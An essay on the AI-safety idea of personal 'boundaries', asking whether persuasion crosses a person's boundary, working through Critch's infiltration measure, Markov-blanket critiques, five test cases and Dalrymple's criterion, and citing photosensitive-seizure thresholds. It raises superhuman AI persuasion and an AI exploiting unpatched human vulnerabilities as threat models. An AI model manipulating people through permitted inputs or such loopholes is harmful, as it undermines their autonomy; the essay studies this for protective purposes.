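# Does persuasion cross a personal boundary? Perception, manipulation and how far permitted inputs can change a person

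## What it means for information to enter a mind

A boundary here means the part of a living system that separates its inside from its surroundings and carries influence in and out. Some writers prefer the word "membrane". A cell has one, and in a looser sense so do a household and a country. Since about 2022, a small group of researchers, most of whom work on AI safety, has explored protecting people from far more capable minds by specifying a boundary around each person and forbidding other agents to cross it. Violence and poisoning clearly cross it, but persuasion is harder to classify, because people have to take in information to live, and information changes whoever takes it in. A rule against changing people from outside would therefore forbid ordinary conversation, while a rule that allowed every message might forbid very little of what a skilled enough persuader would want to do.

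### What a boundary is for

It is hard to make a powerful agent treat people well by telling it what they want, because nobody has a full account of what even one person wants. Preferences conflict and change over time, and an observer has to infer them from behaviour. They are also a poor safeguard against a persuasive agent, because an agent told to satisfy someone's preferences could do so by changing them.

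A boundary could allow a shorter instruction, which is to leave a certain part of the world alone. For this reason, Andrew Critch (2022) treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*. He argues that different observers can often agree on where a boundary lies by measuring how information flows, whereas they can observe a preference only indirectly.

The simplest example is a bacterium. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) describes how its membrane keeps toxins out and has channels that let in what the cell needs for energy. We can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane whole and its channels working, without knowing its preferences, if it has any.

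A house has a boundary that the owner opens on terms. Critch imagines an electrician who comes to make repairs. The electrician may change things inside the house, but only by way of the electrical work that the owner agreed to. He may not slip in uninvited to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault, and he may not rig the thermostat to send messages from the owner's email account. So the boundary restrains helpful visitors as well as hostile ones, and consent to one kind of entry does not extend to others. (If he overhears a phone call about a television series and makes a joke, nobody minds. Small crossings are part of life.)

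Homes also help people bargain. A negotiator can turn down a bad offer only if she has a fallback that the other side cannot spoil, and Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that for many people this fallback is to go home. A national border gives states something similar, and he describes war as largely about violated borders and where the new ones will be drawn. But borders stop goods much better than ideas, because a foreign radio broadcast can reach a kitchen without passing through customs.

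The most ambitious hope for the idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes as davidad. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis in December 2022. It holds that an AI system would very probably leave humanity safe if it kept certain features of the world's future course near zero, and that these features are simple enough for people to understand. He thought the features might be boundary violations. The resulting rule would demand more than "don't kill everyone" but much less than a complete theory of human values. *Safety First*, a short exposition of the hypothesis, separates two goals that people often conflate: avoiding actively harmful outcomes, which may be achievable on its own, and giving people everything they want.

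*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) reduces the programme to two steps, locating the important boundaries and then protecting them, and claims that this would capture much of safety but not all of it. davidad has since marked his 2022 draft as largely outdated by a later research programme, so the draft is better evidence of why people took up the idea than of what he now plans. Boundaries have to be located before they can be protected, and for a mind, locating them is the difficult step.

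### Why a mind is harder than a cell

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which attempts a formal definition, divides the boundary into a passive part that the surroundings mainly control (for a person, roughly the senses) and an active part that the inside mainly controls (roughly speech and movement). Critch calls the inside the viscera, which in a person includes beliefs, values and memories as well as organs. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, a philosophical paper, also builds on the common-sense idea that perception and action bound the mind, but adds that the boundary can sometimes extend to include objects outside the body. If that is right, someone who secretly alters a diary that its owner relies on for her memory may already have reached the inside.

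A person who took in no information could not cross a road or recognise a relative. But the information people take in can also change how they judge what they hear next. A man who comes to trust a newspaper will read next month's reports less critically. If someone persuades a woman to distrust her doctor, she will discount the doctor's next warning, including any warning about the person who persuaded her. Cells differ from minds in this respect. A cell can keep out most of the molecules that reach it and be healthier as a result. It still has to take in food, and many viruses get in because the cell takes them up, but it breaks down most of what it eats, and one meal does not usually alter the channels that will admit the next.

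People can refuse to open a letter or can walk out of a room, but once they are listening, they generally have to understand a sentence before they can judge it, so it has already entered their minds by the time they decide whether to accept it.

A much tighter filter would also have a drawback. Critch observes that people's beliefs and preferences tend to drift towards those of the people around them, often without anything he would call reasoning. He regards this as a feature of human cooperation and suspects that it does a lot to hold societies together. Yet he also calls letting someone else change one's preferences "a profound kind of vulnerability", and says that there is no accepted rule for when preferences should change, as there is in probability for updating beliefs. Both observations seem right, so neither keeping everything out nor ceasing to worry about what gets in is a good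 answer.

### Mutual information and Markov blankets

Two ideas from probability theory recur in attempts to make the boundary precise, and neither needs much mathematics.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer about another. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin in one room and a clerk copies the result onto a card. Before reading the card, an observer has two equally likely possibilities to choose between. After reading it she has one. The card therefore carries one bit about the coin. If the clerk ignored the coin and wrote "heads" or "tails" at random, the card would carry zero bits about it. The general formula, for variables X and Y, is

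I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the variables had nothing to do with each other. For the faithful card there are two pairs that ever occur, each with probability ½, and the formula gives 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent of each other. Suppose the clerk writes down the wrong side of the coin one time in ten. He passes the card to a woman in a closed room, who copies it exactly into a notebook. The notebook and the coin still share about 0.53 bits of information. But the card is a Markov blanket between them, because anyone who has read the card already knows what the notebook contains and would learn nothing more about it by looking at the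 coin.

If a hole is cut in the wall, the woman can see the coin and writes down what it really shows. An observer who has already read the card can then learn about 0.47 bits more about the notebook, on average, by looking at the coin. This quantity, the information that two variables share when a third is already known, is called conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much information about the coin reached the notebook without passing through the card.

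In this analogy, the notebook is a person, the coin is the world, and the card is the person's boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* describes a model in which a person and her environment each influence their own later states and affect each other through a boundary. Ideally, no influence bypasses that boundary. Real people only come close to this, since radiation and an odourless gas can act on the brain without the person perceiving them. Critch's measure of such leaks, called infiltration, counts only information that reaches the inside without passing through the passive boundary.

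These tools have limits. A count of bits doesn't measure whether a message is true or important. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is down" may each settle the same yes-or-no question, even though one of them is false. The result of a paternity test is a single bit and can upend a family, while an evening spent watching rain delivers an enormous number of bits to the eyes and barely changes the watcher. A Markov blanket depends on which variables the modeller chose to include, so two careful people can describe the same person and draw the blanket in different places.

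### Five cases

The competing accounts of when information crosses a boundary are easiest to compare by applying them to the same examples. In each of these, something reaches a person through the eyes or ears and changes them.

1. A friend's true warning. A woman is about to drive home when a friend rings to tell her that the bridge on her route has collapsed. She believes him and takes another road. He has changed her beliefs and her behaviour within a few seconds, and she thanks him for it.

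2. A deafening horn, or a flicker that causes seizures. A stranger sets off an air horn beside a man's ear and damages his hearing. In another version, a video flashes at a rate that brings on a seizure in a viewer with photosensitive epilepsy. Sound and light arrive by the usual route, but the harm does not depend on the victim understanding anything.

3. An advertisement timed to a moment of weakness. A betting company works out from a customer's records that he gambles most when he is alone late at night after losing money. It sends him an accurate, legal offer at just those times. The same offer at noon would probably leave him cold.

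4. A campaign of true but selected facts. For a year a pressure group sends a voter reports of accidents at one kind of power station. Every report is accurate. The group never mentions how rare the accidents are or how many people die from the alternatives, and she ends the year with a badly distorted view of the risk.

5. A companion who changes what a person values. A man talks every day for several years to a companion, who might be human or artificial. The companion warms to some of his interests and lets others drop. By the end he cares about different things and has let old loyalties go. He is glad of the change, although the man he was at the start would have been dismayed by it.

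Almost everyone will agree that the warning is innocent and the horn is an assault, so a view that denies either has a problem from the start. The other three cases divide people for different reasons. The advertisement is worrying because of its timing, and the campaign because of what it leaves out. With the companion, it is hard even to say whether the man's earlier or later judgement should count.

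Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, so the horn is not persuasion. Manipulation is the objectionable part of persuasion, but people disagree about what makes it objectionable. One common answer is that it bypasses a person's reasoning. There are other answers, and which of the five cases count as manipulation depends on the answer chosen.

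### Two separate questions

Arguments about persuasion and boundaries often confuse the conceptual question of which inputs cross a person's boundary with the factual question of how far permitted inputs can change that person. Permitted inputs are information that reaches a person through the senses and that the person has not refused. The factual question becomes pressing if there could be a superior persuader, an agent much better than any human at predicting and changing what a given individual thinks and wants.

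How much persuasion changes people and whether it crosses a boundary are separate questions. Even if the best campaign moved hardly anyone, it could still violate a boundary. The size of the effect doesn't matter on any view that defines the violation by how the influence works. Someone who breaks into a house and takes nothing has still trespassed, and an advertiser who tries to exploit a gambler's low moments may wrong him even when he deletes the message.

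Suppose instead that persuasion has no limits, and a superior persuader could talk anyone into anything within a week. This might still cross no boundary if the definition treats everything that arrives through the senses as permitted input. Under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a person could listen to such a persuader and come away with new convictions and loyalties without any infiltration having occurred.

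Experiments on persuasion therefore cannot show where the boundary lies, however good they are. Calling a message permitted does not reduce its effect on a person, so the definition is no evidence that the message is safe.

The two questions are connected because a boundary is meant to protect someone, and how well a given definition does that depends on how much permitted inputs can change a person. If they can only nudge people, a definition that allows all speech gives up little protection, and the dispute over the advertisement and the selected facts is mostly about manners and consumer law. If months of permitted conversation can give a person new values, the same definition would protect that person's body but leave most of their mind open to whoever is most persuasive, and its defenders would need another rule to cover speech.

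## The view that nothing crosses if it comes through the senses

The most permissive view of persuasion holds that an influence crosses a person's boundary only if it gets inside by some route other than the senses. A tasteless drug slipped into someone's tea crosses the boundary, but a sentence, song or film never does. The view follows from the formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, and the details of that definition explain both the view's appeal and its weaknesses.

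### Critch's definition

Critch sets four conditions for a living system. The system is part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its viscera causally from everything else. The boundary has passive features that carry influence inward and active features that carry influence outward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true, which is roughly what it means for the system to stay alive.

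To make this exact, he lets time run in steps and writes W for the complete state of the world at one step, down to the last detail. Each state depends only on the one before it. He then splits W into four parts:

- E, the environment, which is everything outside the person, including whoever is talking to her;
- P, the passive boundary (her perceptions);
- A, the active boundary (her actions);
- V, the viscera.

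The four parts are sets of features. Every feature of the world belongs to exactly one of them, but the parts need not occupy separate regions of space.

If the boundary were perfect, E at one step would have no direct effect on V or A at the next, and V would have no direct effect on E or P. Infiltration measures how far a real boundary falls short of this in the inward direction:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ).

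In the formula, I is mutual information, and the upright bar means "for someone who already knows". An observer might already know everything about a woman's inner state, actions and perceptions at this moment. The mutual information measures how many more bits that observer would learn about her next inner state and next action by also looking at the rest of the world. The probabilities come from φ, a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Agg is any method of turning one number per step into a single score, such as taking the average or the maximum.

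A mirror measure, exfiltration, covers leaks in the other direction:

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ).

A scanner that read thoughts directly from the brain would raise exfiltration, and Lakin describes low exfiltration as privacy. But a man who tells a stranger all about himself exfiltrates nothing, because his words belong to A. A persuader needs to know the person he is persuading, and he could build a detailed picture of her from her conversation and purchases while both measures stayed at zero.

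Speech scores zero for infiltration in the same way. At the first step, the speaker, who is part of E, decides what to say. At the second, the sound reaches the listener's ear, in P. At the third, the listener believes what she heard, and V has changed. An observer who knew exactly what she heard at the second step would learn nothing more about her new belief by examining the speaker.

### Four very simple minds

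In this example, each part of the world holds a single bit. E and P are independent fair coins, and V starts in a known state. The example leaves out A and varies only how the mind sets V at the next step.

| How the mind sets V | Bits V takes from P | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both coins | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous: copies P | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky: copies P nine times in ten, E once in ten | about 0.71 | about 0.05 |
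| Implant: copies E | 0 | 1 |

The credulous mind believes whatever it perceives. Its contents, V, are completely rewritten at every step, but anyone who knows its perceptions, P, can predict them, so also knowing the environment, E, adds no information. With the implant, P doesn't help predict V, but E determines it, so E provides one full bit of information about V.

The leaky mind copies E a tenth of the time, and E disagrees with P in half of those cases. An observer who knows only P therefore expects V to differ from P 5 times in 100, which leaves about 0.286 bits of uncertainty about V. If the observer also knows E, no uncertainty is left in the half of cases where E agrees with P. In the other half, there is a 10 per cent chance that V differs from P, which leaves about 0.469 bits. The average is about 0.234 bits, so knowing E reduces the uncertainty by about 0.05 bits.

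So the leaky mind scores worse than the credulous one, although its senses determine its contents nine times in ten. The problem remains with larger minds, since a persuader who set a million bits of V through the ears would still score zero, while any leak at all would score worse.

### Verdicts on the five cases

On this view, the friend's warning about the bridge scores zero as a crossing, as it should. The advertisement, the campaign of selected facts and the companion also score zero, since all three work through what the person sees and hears.

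The horn and the flicker are harder for this view to explain, because their sound and light arrive through P like any other, so they too produce no infiltration. Critch's other conditions offer a defender a partial answer. They require a boundary to keep working, and a horn that destroys a man's hearing destroys part of his boundary, so it can count as damage even though nothing leaks through. The flicker, however, leaves the eyes unharmed. One could say that the seizure interrupts the viewer's decision-making for a few minutes, but so does falling asleep. David Dalrymple avoids the problem by interpreting the boundary so that abnormal or overwhelming inputs do cross it.

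### The case for the view

The best argument for drawing the line at the senses is that people who disagree about almost everything else could agree on where it lies. A Catholic and an atheist may well agree on whether anyone drugged a man, even if they will probably never agree on whether his conversion harmed him. Critch conjectures, in a passage he marks as speculation, that very different living systems tend to arrive at standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. Preferences that agents can state in widely understood terms, such as mutual information and causation, should be easier for others to recognise and accept than idiosyncratic ones. He suspects that there is a theorem here but does not prove one.

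The view also leaves speech free. Under any stricter account, someone has to judge whether a message was manipulative, and that person gains power over what everyone else may hear. Governments have often accused dissidents of poisoning minds. An official who enforced only the rule against infiltration would not have to judge what dissidents write.

In the discussion under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), one contributor suggests that someone distracted by another person's speech should usually take responsibility for trying to become less distractible. This is because it is hard to know where other people's boundaries are, and if people could simply announce their own, they could use them to extort concessions. The contributor makes an exception for extreme cases, such as an air horn in the ear.

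I think these are good reasons to want a line of this kind somewhere in the law.

They do not show that a person is safe from inputs the boundary permits. A defender of the view does not have to claim that, and can consistently hold that fraud or cruel advertising is wrong for reasons unrelated to boundaries.

### Whether a conversion shows up anywhere

Besides infiltration, Critch's definition includes a description of how a living system makes decisions, and a change of values might show up in that description.

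He defines a decision rule as a function that takes the current V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A:

r : V × A × P → Δ(V × A),

where Δ means "probability distributions over". E is not among the inputs. (A matching situation rule predicts the next P and E from A, P and E.) Description error is the gap between what a decision rule predicts and what the person really does. Critch offers two ways to measure it. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, of someone who relies on the rule. The other is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift probability to turn the prediction into the truth. He requires only that the error be zero exactly when the rule is right.

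So if a rule that ignores E makes no error at any step, there is no infiltration, because the rule could not be perfect if E had a direct effect. Critch stresses that low error does not mean the decisions are good; a rule can perfectly describe the decisions of someone who is easily fooled.

Suppose a woman spends 95 evenings in 100 with her family and the rest at the meetings of a sect. A missionary talks to her for a year, and afterwards the proportions are reversed. If any rule is allowed, the conversion goes undetected. Because V is one of the inputs, the rule can be "do what you currently care about, and come to care about what a trusted speaker recommends", which describes her equally well before, during and after the missionary's visits. Whenever infiltration is zero, her actual way of responding is a rule that fits each step exactly.

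The result changes if the rule has her original values built in and goes on predicting 95 family evenings in 100. Before the conversion its error is zero. Afterwards it is

0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.95),

or about 3.8 bits an evening. Infiltration is still zero throughout.

Critch leaves the choice of rule open. One of his examples is a procedure that updates beliefs on the evidence and then picks actions that score well on some utility function. If that function stays fixed, the companion who changes what a man values will increase the rule's error. Critch also requires that a system's choices not ruin the future accuracy of its own rule, so the convert, if described by a fixed rule, has in some sense failed to survive as the decision-maker she was. Little has happened to her if the rule is flexible.

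If the values were fixed, the error would also rise when someone became a parent or left the sect, and it would not show who caused the change or whether the change was bad. The campaign of selected facts could still go undetected, since it can change the voter's beliefs without changing her values. The main problem is that someone has to decide which values to build in, and Critch wanted boundaries partly so that nobody would have to start from a person's preferences.

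### Lakin's use of the same measure

Chris Lakin has written several short posts that explain Critch's idea and apply it to safety. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* he defines boundary violations as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* he again uses infiltration to measure the piercing of a membrane, but also writes that a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can "hold off informational manipulation", and that someone whose mental boundary is intact has not been manipulated.

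These claims conflict if P is the senses, because manipulation mostly consists of talking to people, and talking scores zero. The measure also doesn't count the selective filtering by which, on Lakin's account, people protect their minds. In the table of simple minds, the one that ignores everything and the one that believes everything both score zero. Lakin explains in a comment that an agent strengthens its membrane by minimising infiltration, but a gullible person could minimise it perfectly and remain just as gullible.

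In the discussion under the safety post, one contributor asks whether it is a violation when a cell lets in a virus, or when it lets in nutrients, and cannot distinguish the two without mentioning the cell's preferences. A lie that someone believes is much like the virus, since it arrives by the proper channel while that channel is working normally.

A commenter on the Markov-blanket post says it does not help very much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the known attack surface. The commenter's remedy is to live sealed off from a dangerous environment, possibly for a very long time, until you are ready to take input. That would certainly work against persuasion, but it would also keep out the friend who calls about the bridge.

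Lakin could keep the measure and drop the claim about manipulation. His boundary would then protect brains from implants and drugs but leave persuasion to some other rule. Or he could keep the claim and move the boundary. He seems to do this in the Markov-blanket post, where he gives a person's skin as the physical boundary and her "interpretation/cognition" as the informational one.

### Whether outsiders can do the counting

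The argument that third parties can verify a violation assumes that they can find the boundary. In November 2023, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that they could not find it using Markov blankets, an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat.

Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small patch of space at each moment. A Markov blanket is then a fixed set of these patches. It is easy to draw one around a grasshopper that sits still or moves along a known path. But a real grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees, so any set of patches chosen in advance will miss it in some histories or include a lot of empty air in others. The set can't be chosen after the jump, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone knows how things turn out. The model could instead have a variable that means "the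 grasshopper, wherever it is", but defining that variable requires already having identified the grasshopper, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

John Wentworth replied that this objection assumes too narrow an idea of a blanket. The variables can be quantities other than patches of space, such as the temperature of the skin wherever the skin is, as long as they make the inside and the outside independent. Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed. He still thought that variables defined so freely might have no simple relation to the underlying causes, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is. So the objection fails as a proof that blankets cannot follow a moving agent, but nobody in the exchange produced a method for finding a blanket that does. According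 to Lakin's summary, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical definition could not exist.

Lakin hopes an AI system might find people's blankets by causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables affect which. He once asked a causal discovery researcher whether this could work on real agents, and remembers the answer as something like "possibly".

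*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, raises a more basic philosophical doubt. It distinguishes two meanings of "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a scientist's model. A "Friston blanket", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but Friston blankets need further assumptions. A rule for protecting people needs something like a Friston blanket, because a boundary that is intact only in a model would not protect anyone. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on the paper, goes further and denies that organisms have stable blankets at all, because living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

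These disputes make it harder to say exactly how much an implant or a gas infiltrates. They do not change the result for persuasion through speech, because speech has zero infiltration under any blanket that puts all of hearing in P.

### The choice of histories

The score also depends on φ, the distribution over histories. Critch derives φ from the laws of the world and a starting distribution, but nobody fully knows either, so an observer has to choose which histories to treat as likely.

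The implant in the table scored one bit because E and P were independent. Suppose instead that they agree 99% of the time. The implant still copies E directly into V and ignores the senses, but an observer who knows P can now nearly always guess E, so the score drops to about 0.08 bits. If E never varied, the score would be zero. A drug that had always been in the water at the same dose would therefore score zero, however strongly it affected people.

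Rare attacks also score close to zero. If E is a switch that someone turns on in one history out of a thousand, a device that copies it into the brain scores about 0.01 bits. Depending on the choice of Agg, an attack that rarely operates over time can also get a low score. An implant that works on one known day in a thousand scores a thousandth of a bit per day if Agg is the average, but a whole bit if Agg is the maximum.

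A better test might be whether V would change if someone deliberately changed E and held everything else fixed. This would detect the drug in the water, because changing the dose would change the people. It would not detect influence on the credulous mind, which scores zero under every distribution and in every such experiment, because changing the speaker has no effect when the sound at the ear is held fixed.

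### Moving the passive boundary inward

Critch describes the passive boundary, P, as perception, but perception has many stages. Light strikes the retina, the brain picks out letters, and the reader understands a sentence. P could sit at any of these stages. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* concludes that the mind has nested boundaries at several scales, which suggests there may be no single correct place to put P.

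Moving P outward to include everything at the surface of the body gives odd results. A bullet would be part of P for an instant on its way in. With short enough time steps, an observer who knew the full state of the surface could predict the wound without looking at the gunman, so the shooting would produce no infiltration, though it would still wreck the boundary. Critch mentions that one could add a setting for the length of a step and doubts that it is crucial, but it seems to be crucial in the case of a bullet.

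Moving P inward is more promising. Suppose P is what a person has understood, and the ears and the early stages of hearing count as part of E. The flicker then becomes a violation, because it acts on the brain without the viewer understanding anything. So does a tone of voice that a listener doesn't notice but that makes her trust the speaker. If the tone is independent of what she understood, and her attitude follows what she understood nine times in ten and the tone once in ten, the calculation is the same as for the leaky mind and the score is about 0.05 bits.

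The scores in the other cases change less. The voter understands every accident report she reads, so the campaign still scores zero. The gambler understands the offer, and choosing to make it at midnight adds nothing to the score, because his tiredness is already part of V, which the formula takes as known. The companion would score something for warmth that affects the man without his noticing, but nothing for the years of conversation, which he understands.

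This version also loses much of the original's appeal. An outsider can often tell whether a signal came through someone's ears, but it is much harder to tell whether the signal changed her mind through her understanding. Understanding also fits poorly into P, which the environment is supposed to control, because how people interpret a sentence depends heavily on what they already believe. Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of agents Critch compares with his own, doubted for a similar reason that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts. He expected that both sides would control some features, or that neither would. Critch answered that one could assign each feature to whichever side has more control over it, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. That test might classify a person's interpretation of an ambiguous remark as one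 of her actions.

One could go further and let P be only what a person accepts after reflection. More influences would then count as violations, but the person's moods, habits and first impressions would count as part of her surroundings. A sceptic in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suspects that every definition of a membrane either leaves easy ways to destroy someone without piercing it, or covers so much that people pierce each other's membranes all day and implied consent has to determine which piercings are acceptable. This suspicion is unproven, but it fits what happens when P moves. If P is placed at the ear, the definition is fairly easy to apply but lets all persuasion through. If P is placed further in, the definition can separate some kinds of persuasion from others, but only with a theory of which mental processes belong to the person and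 which merely happen to her.

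## The view that only abnormal or overwhelming inputs cross

On David Dalrymple's account, ordinary speech does not cross a person's boundary, but some sights and sounds do because they are so far outside the normal range. A rule that permitted all sensory input could not explain what is wrong with blowing an air horn in someone's ear. Dalrymple gave this account in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, replying to a commenter who had listed seven awkward acts and asked which of them pierce a membrane.

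### The prediction-error criterion

Dalrymple compares two models of the same person. Both divide the world into the same parts, such as surroundings, perceptions, actions and inner state. In the first model, the surroundings can affect the inner state only through perception. The second may include any direct links that improve its predictions. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's.

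He gives this only in words. One way to write it is

gap(a) = error of the perception-only model if a happens − error of the best unrestricted model if a happens,

where the act a pierces the boundary if gap(a) is larger than the gap without it.

The second model is included so that ordinary unpredictability does not count as a crossing. Nobody can predict whether a woman will call heads or tails, so both models do equally badly and there is no gap between them. Because the outcome is compared with what would have happened otherwise, people are responsible only for the difference they make.

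Suppose the perception-only model represents a cartoon as a story with colours, and gives a viewer a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing consciousness during the next minute. For a girl with photosensitive epilepsy, a burst of flashing raises the true chance to one half. The model's average error is then about 5 bits of surprise. The unrestricted model can link the flashing directly to the seizure, so its average error is 1 bit, which is the uncertainty of any even chance. The gap is about 4 bits, and without the flashing it would be close to zero. When the friend rings about the collapsed bridge, there is no gap, because both models predict that the driver will take another road.

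The criterion is closely related to infiltration. If the perception-only model recorded every detail of the light reaching the girl's eyes and predicted as well as such a model can, the gap in bits would equal Critch's infiltration for that step, and the flicker would score zero again. The criterion therefore gives a different result because of what the model leaves out. Dalrymple has in mind a simplified model that describes people by what they perceive, think and do. A seizure doesn't fit that description, and he counts any internal changes "not well-modelled as mental states" as damage.

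### Dalrymple's seven verdicts

On this view, speech that distracts someone probably does not cross a personal boundary. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. He judges an influence by whether it follows the usual flow of information through the senses. According to him, a sound crosses if it causes damage or exceeds the boundary's "operating conditions", and he thinks certain superstimuli (artificial signals stronger than those the senses normally meet) would do so.

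Sealing a man inside his house with concrete probably crosses his boundary, although nobody touches him. A model that assumes he can walk out to a nearby street, as people normally can, starts to fail. If he was already a prisoner in the house, the concrete makes no further difference, so it does not cross. Destroying someone's food sources almost surely does not cross, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not, because Dalrymple does not count omissions as having counterfactual impact. He would cover food and clean water with separate positive goals. Giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway is probably fine too, as long as the food is normal and they have the usual control over whether to accept it.

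The remaining two verdicts concern advertising. A trader offers a customer a bad deal, knowing that she will accept because of an advertisement she has just seen. Dalrymple says this definitely does not cross the boundary, since the trader exploits a tendency that he did not corrupt. If the trader also showed her the advertisement, Dalrymple's verdict is "maybe", because an advertisement crosses if it is an unprecedented superstimulus but not if it works in the way people typically influence each other.

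He is unhappy with this, writing that existing advertising is "already pretty bad" and calling the case a weak point of the whole concept. Preventing psychological harm, including superpersuasion (persuasion well beyond human skill), would need additional criteria. He mentions barring autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, and a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven. That criterion requires modelling mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is certainly not completely accurate scientifically.

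The betting company in the third case falls between the two advertising verdicts. It did not cause the man's weakness late at night, so it is permitted to exploit it, but it does send the message that prompts the bet. An accurate offer on a phone at midnight is hardly unprecedented, so the most likely verdict is that nothing crosses the boundary. The campaign of selected facts gets the same verdict, because slanted reports are a normal part of politics.

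### Breaking a person's picture of the world

Critch makes a related claim about abstractions. No one can keep track of the world in full, so people reason with a simplified picture of it. He writes Abstr for the map from the full state of the world, w, to the simplified one, T for the way the world changes, and T′ for the way the picture changes. The picture is useful if

T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w)).

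Predicting within the simplified picture gives roughly the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying. An AI system that breaks this match takes away people's ability to choose actions for the effects they want, which Critch counts as a kind of boundary violation.

Dalrymple and Critch both treat broken predictions as a sign of violation, but Dalrymple means an observer's predictions about the person, while Critch means the person's own predictions about the world. Their views therefore give different verdicts on the selected facts. An observer would expect the voter to fear the power station after a year of accident reports, so her fear shows no sign of violation by Dalrymple's test. But her own picture of the world has become inaccurate, because she took the reports as a fair sample. On Critch's claim, she has a complaint against the pressure group. The friend who rings about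 the bridge, by contrast, corrects an inaccurate picture.

Broken predictions alone do not distinguish a swindler from an honest person, because honest people also upset each other's expectations about the world. The inventors of the telephone did so on a vast scale, and a shopkeeper does so when she unexpectedly halves her prices.

### Flicker and overload

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* in which large red and blue fields alternated 12 times a second for a few seconds. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) reports that 685 children went to hospital, and that an official report concluded that more than a tenth of all viewers had symptoms such as headache or dizziness. *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005) reports that only 24% of those who had a seizure during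 the cartoon had ever had one before. So most of them had no reason to look away. Even a viewer who knows the danger may be too slow, since people need at least 160 milliseconds to react to what they see, and a video at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time.

The flashing causes a seizure by exciting a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex and making them fire in a common rhythm. The viewer doesn't have to understand anything, so regulators can set limits on the signal alone. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) estimates that flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people. According to the paper, the risk comes from flashes brighter than 20 candelas per square metre, repeated 3 to 60 times a second, that fill at least 10 to 25% of the visual field. Red flashes and oscillating stripes increase the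 risk.

Such limits appear to work. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a model of the 2001 British limits in which, if broadcasters complied, only 0.1% of people who would respond to the worst possible flicker on a 60-inch television would remain at risk. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that fewer seizures were attributed to television in Japan after the country introduced its rules. It also describes two children whose seizures came from novelty pens, which broadcasting rules don't cover.

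These limits are good evidence for Dalrymple's approach because they don't refer to anyone's beliefs or wishes, and a computer program can check a video against them. They also set a threshold for light, whereas a commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* found it hard to say how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation. People routinely expose each other to some toxins, such as the carbon dioxide in breath and the alcohol in wine. People also already regard a deliberate breach of the limits as an attack. Malicious users posted flashing animations on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums in 2008, and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send flashing images with intent to harm a person with epilepsy.

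The flicker limits are also slight evidence against the suspicion that any definition of a membrane will be either too weak or too broad. They protect nearly everyone at risk and still allow almost all television, because photosensitive brains are mostly vulnerable to the same few features of light. Measurements of a sentence can't be used in the same way to predict whether it will cause distress, since "Your brother is home" is good news in one family and terrifying in another.

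Even for light, people have found the limits of the normal range largely by accident. Britain wrote its first guidelines after a noodle advertisement caused at least three seizures in 1993. The red and blue fields in the *Pokémon* episode differed in brightness by only 25 candelas per square metre, and guidelines began to list red flashes as a risk only after that episode. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that experiments generally varied one feature at a time, so researchers know little about combinations. They also mention a report of one person whose brain could respond to imagining flashes. If the report is right, a vivid description might have some of the same effect as a strobe light.

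A participant in the same discussion as Dalrymple doubts that people could ever patch enough vulnerabilities of this kind. Patching every one that humans can find would probably be useless against a clever AI system trying to hurt someone, because the system could find others. It took decades to chart a few features of flashing light, and there are far more ways to combine words.

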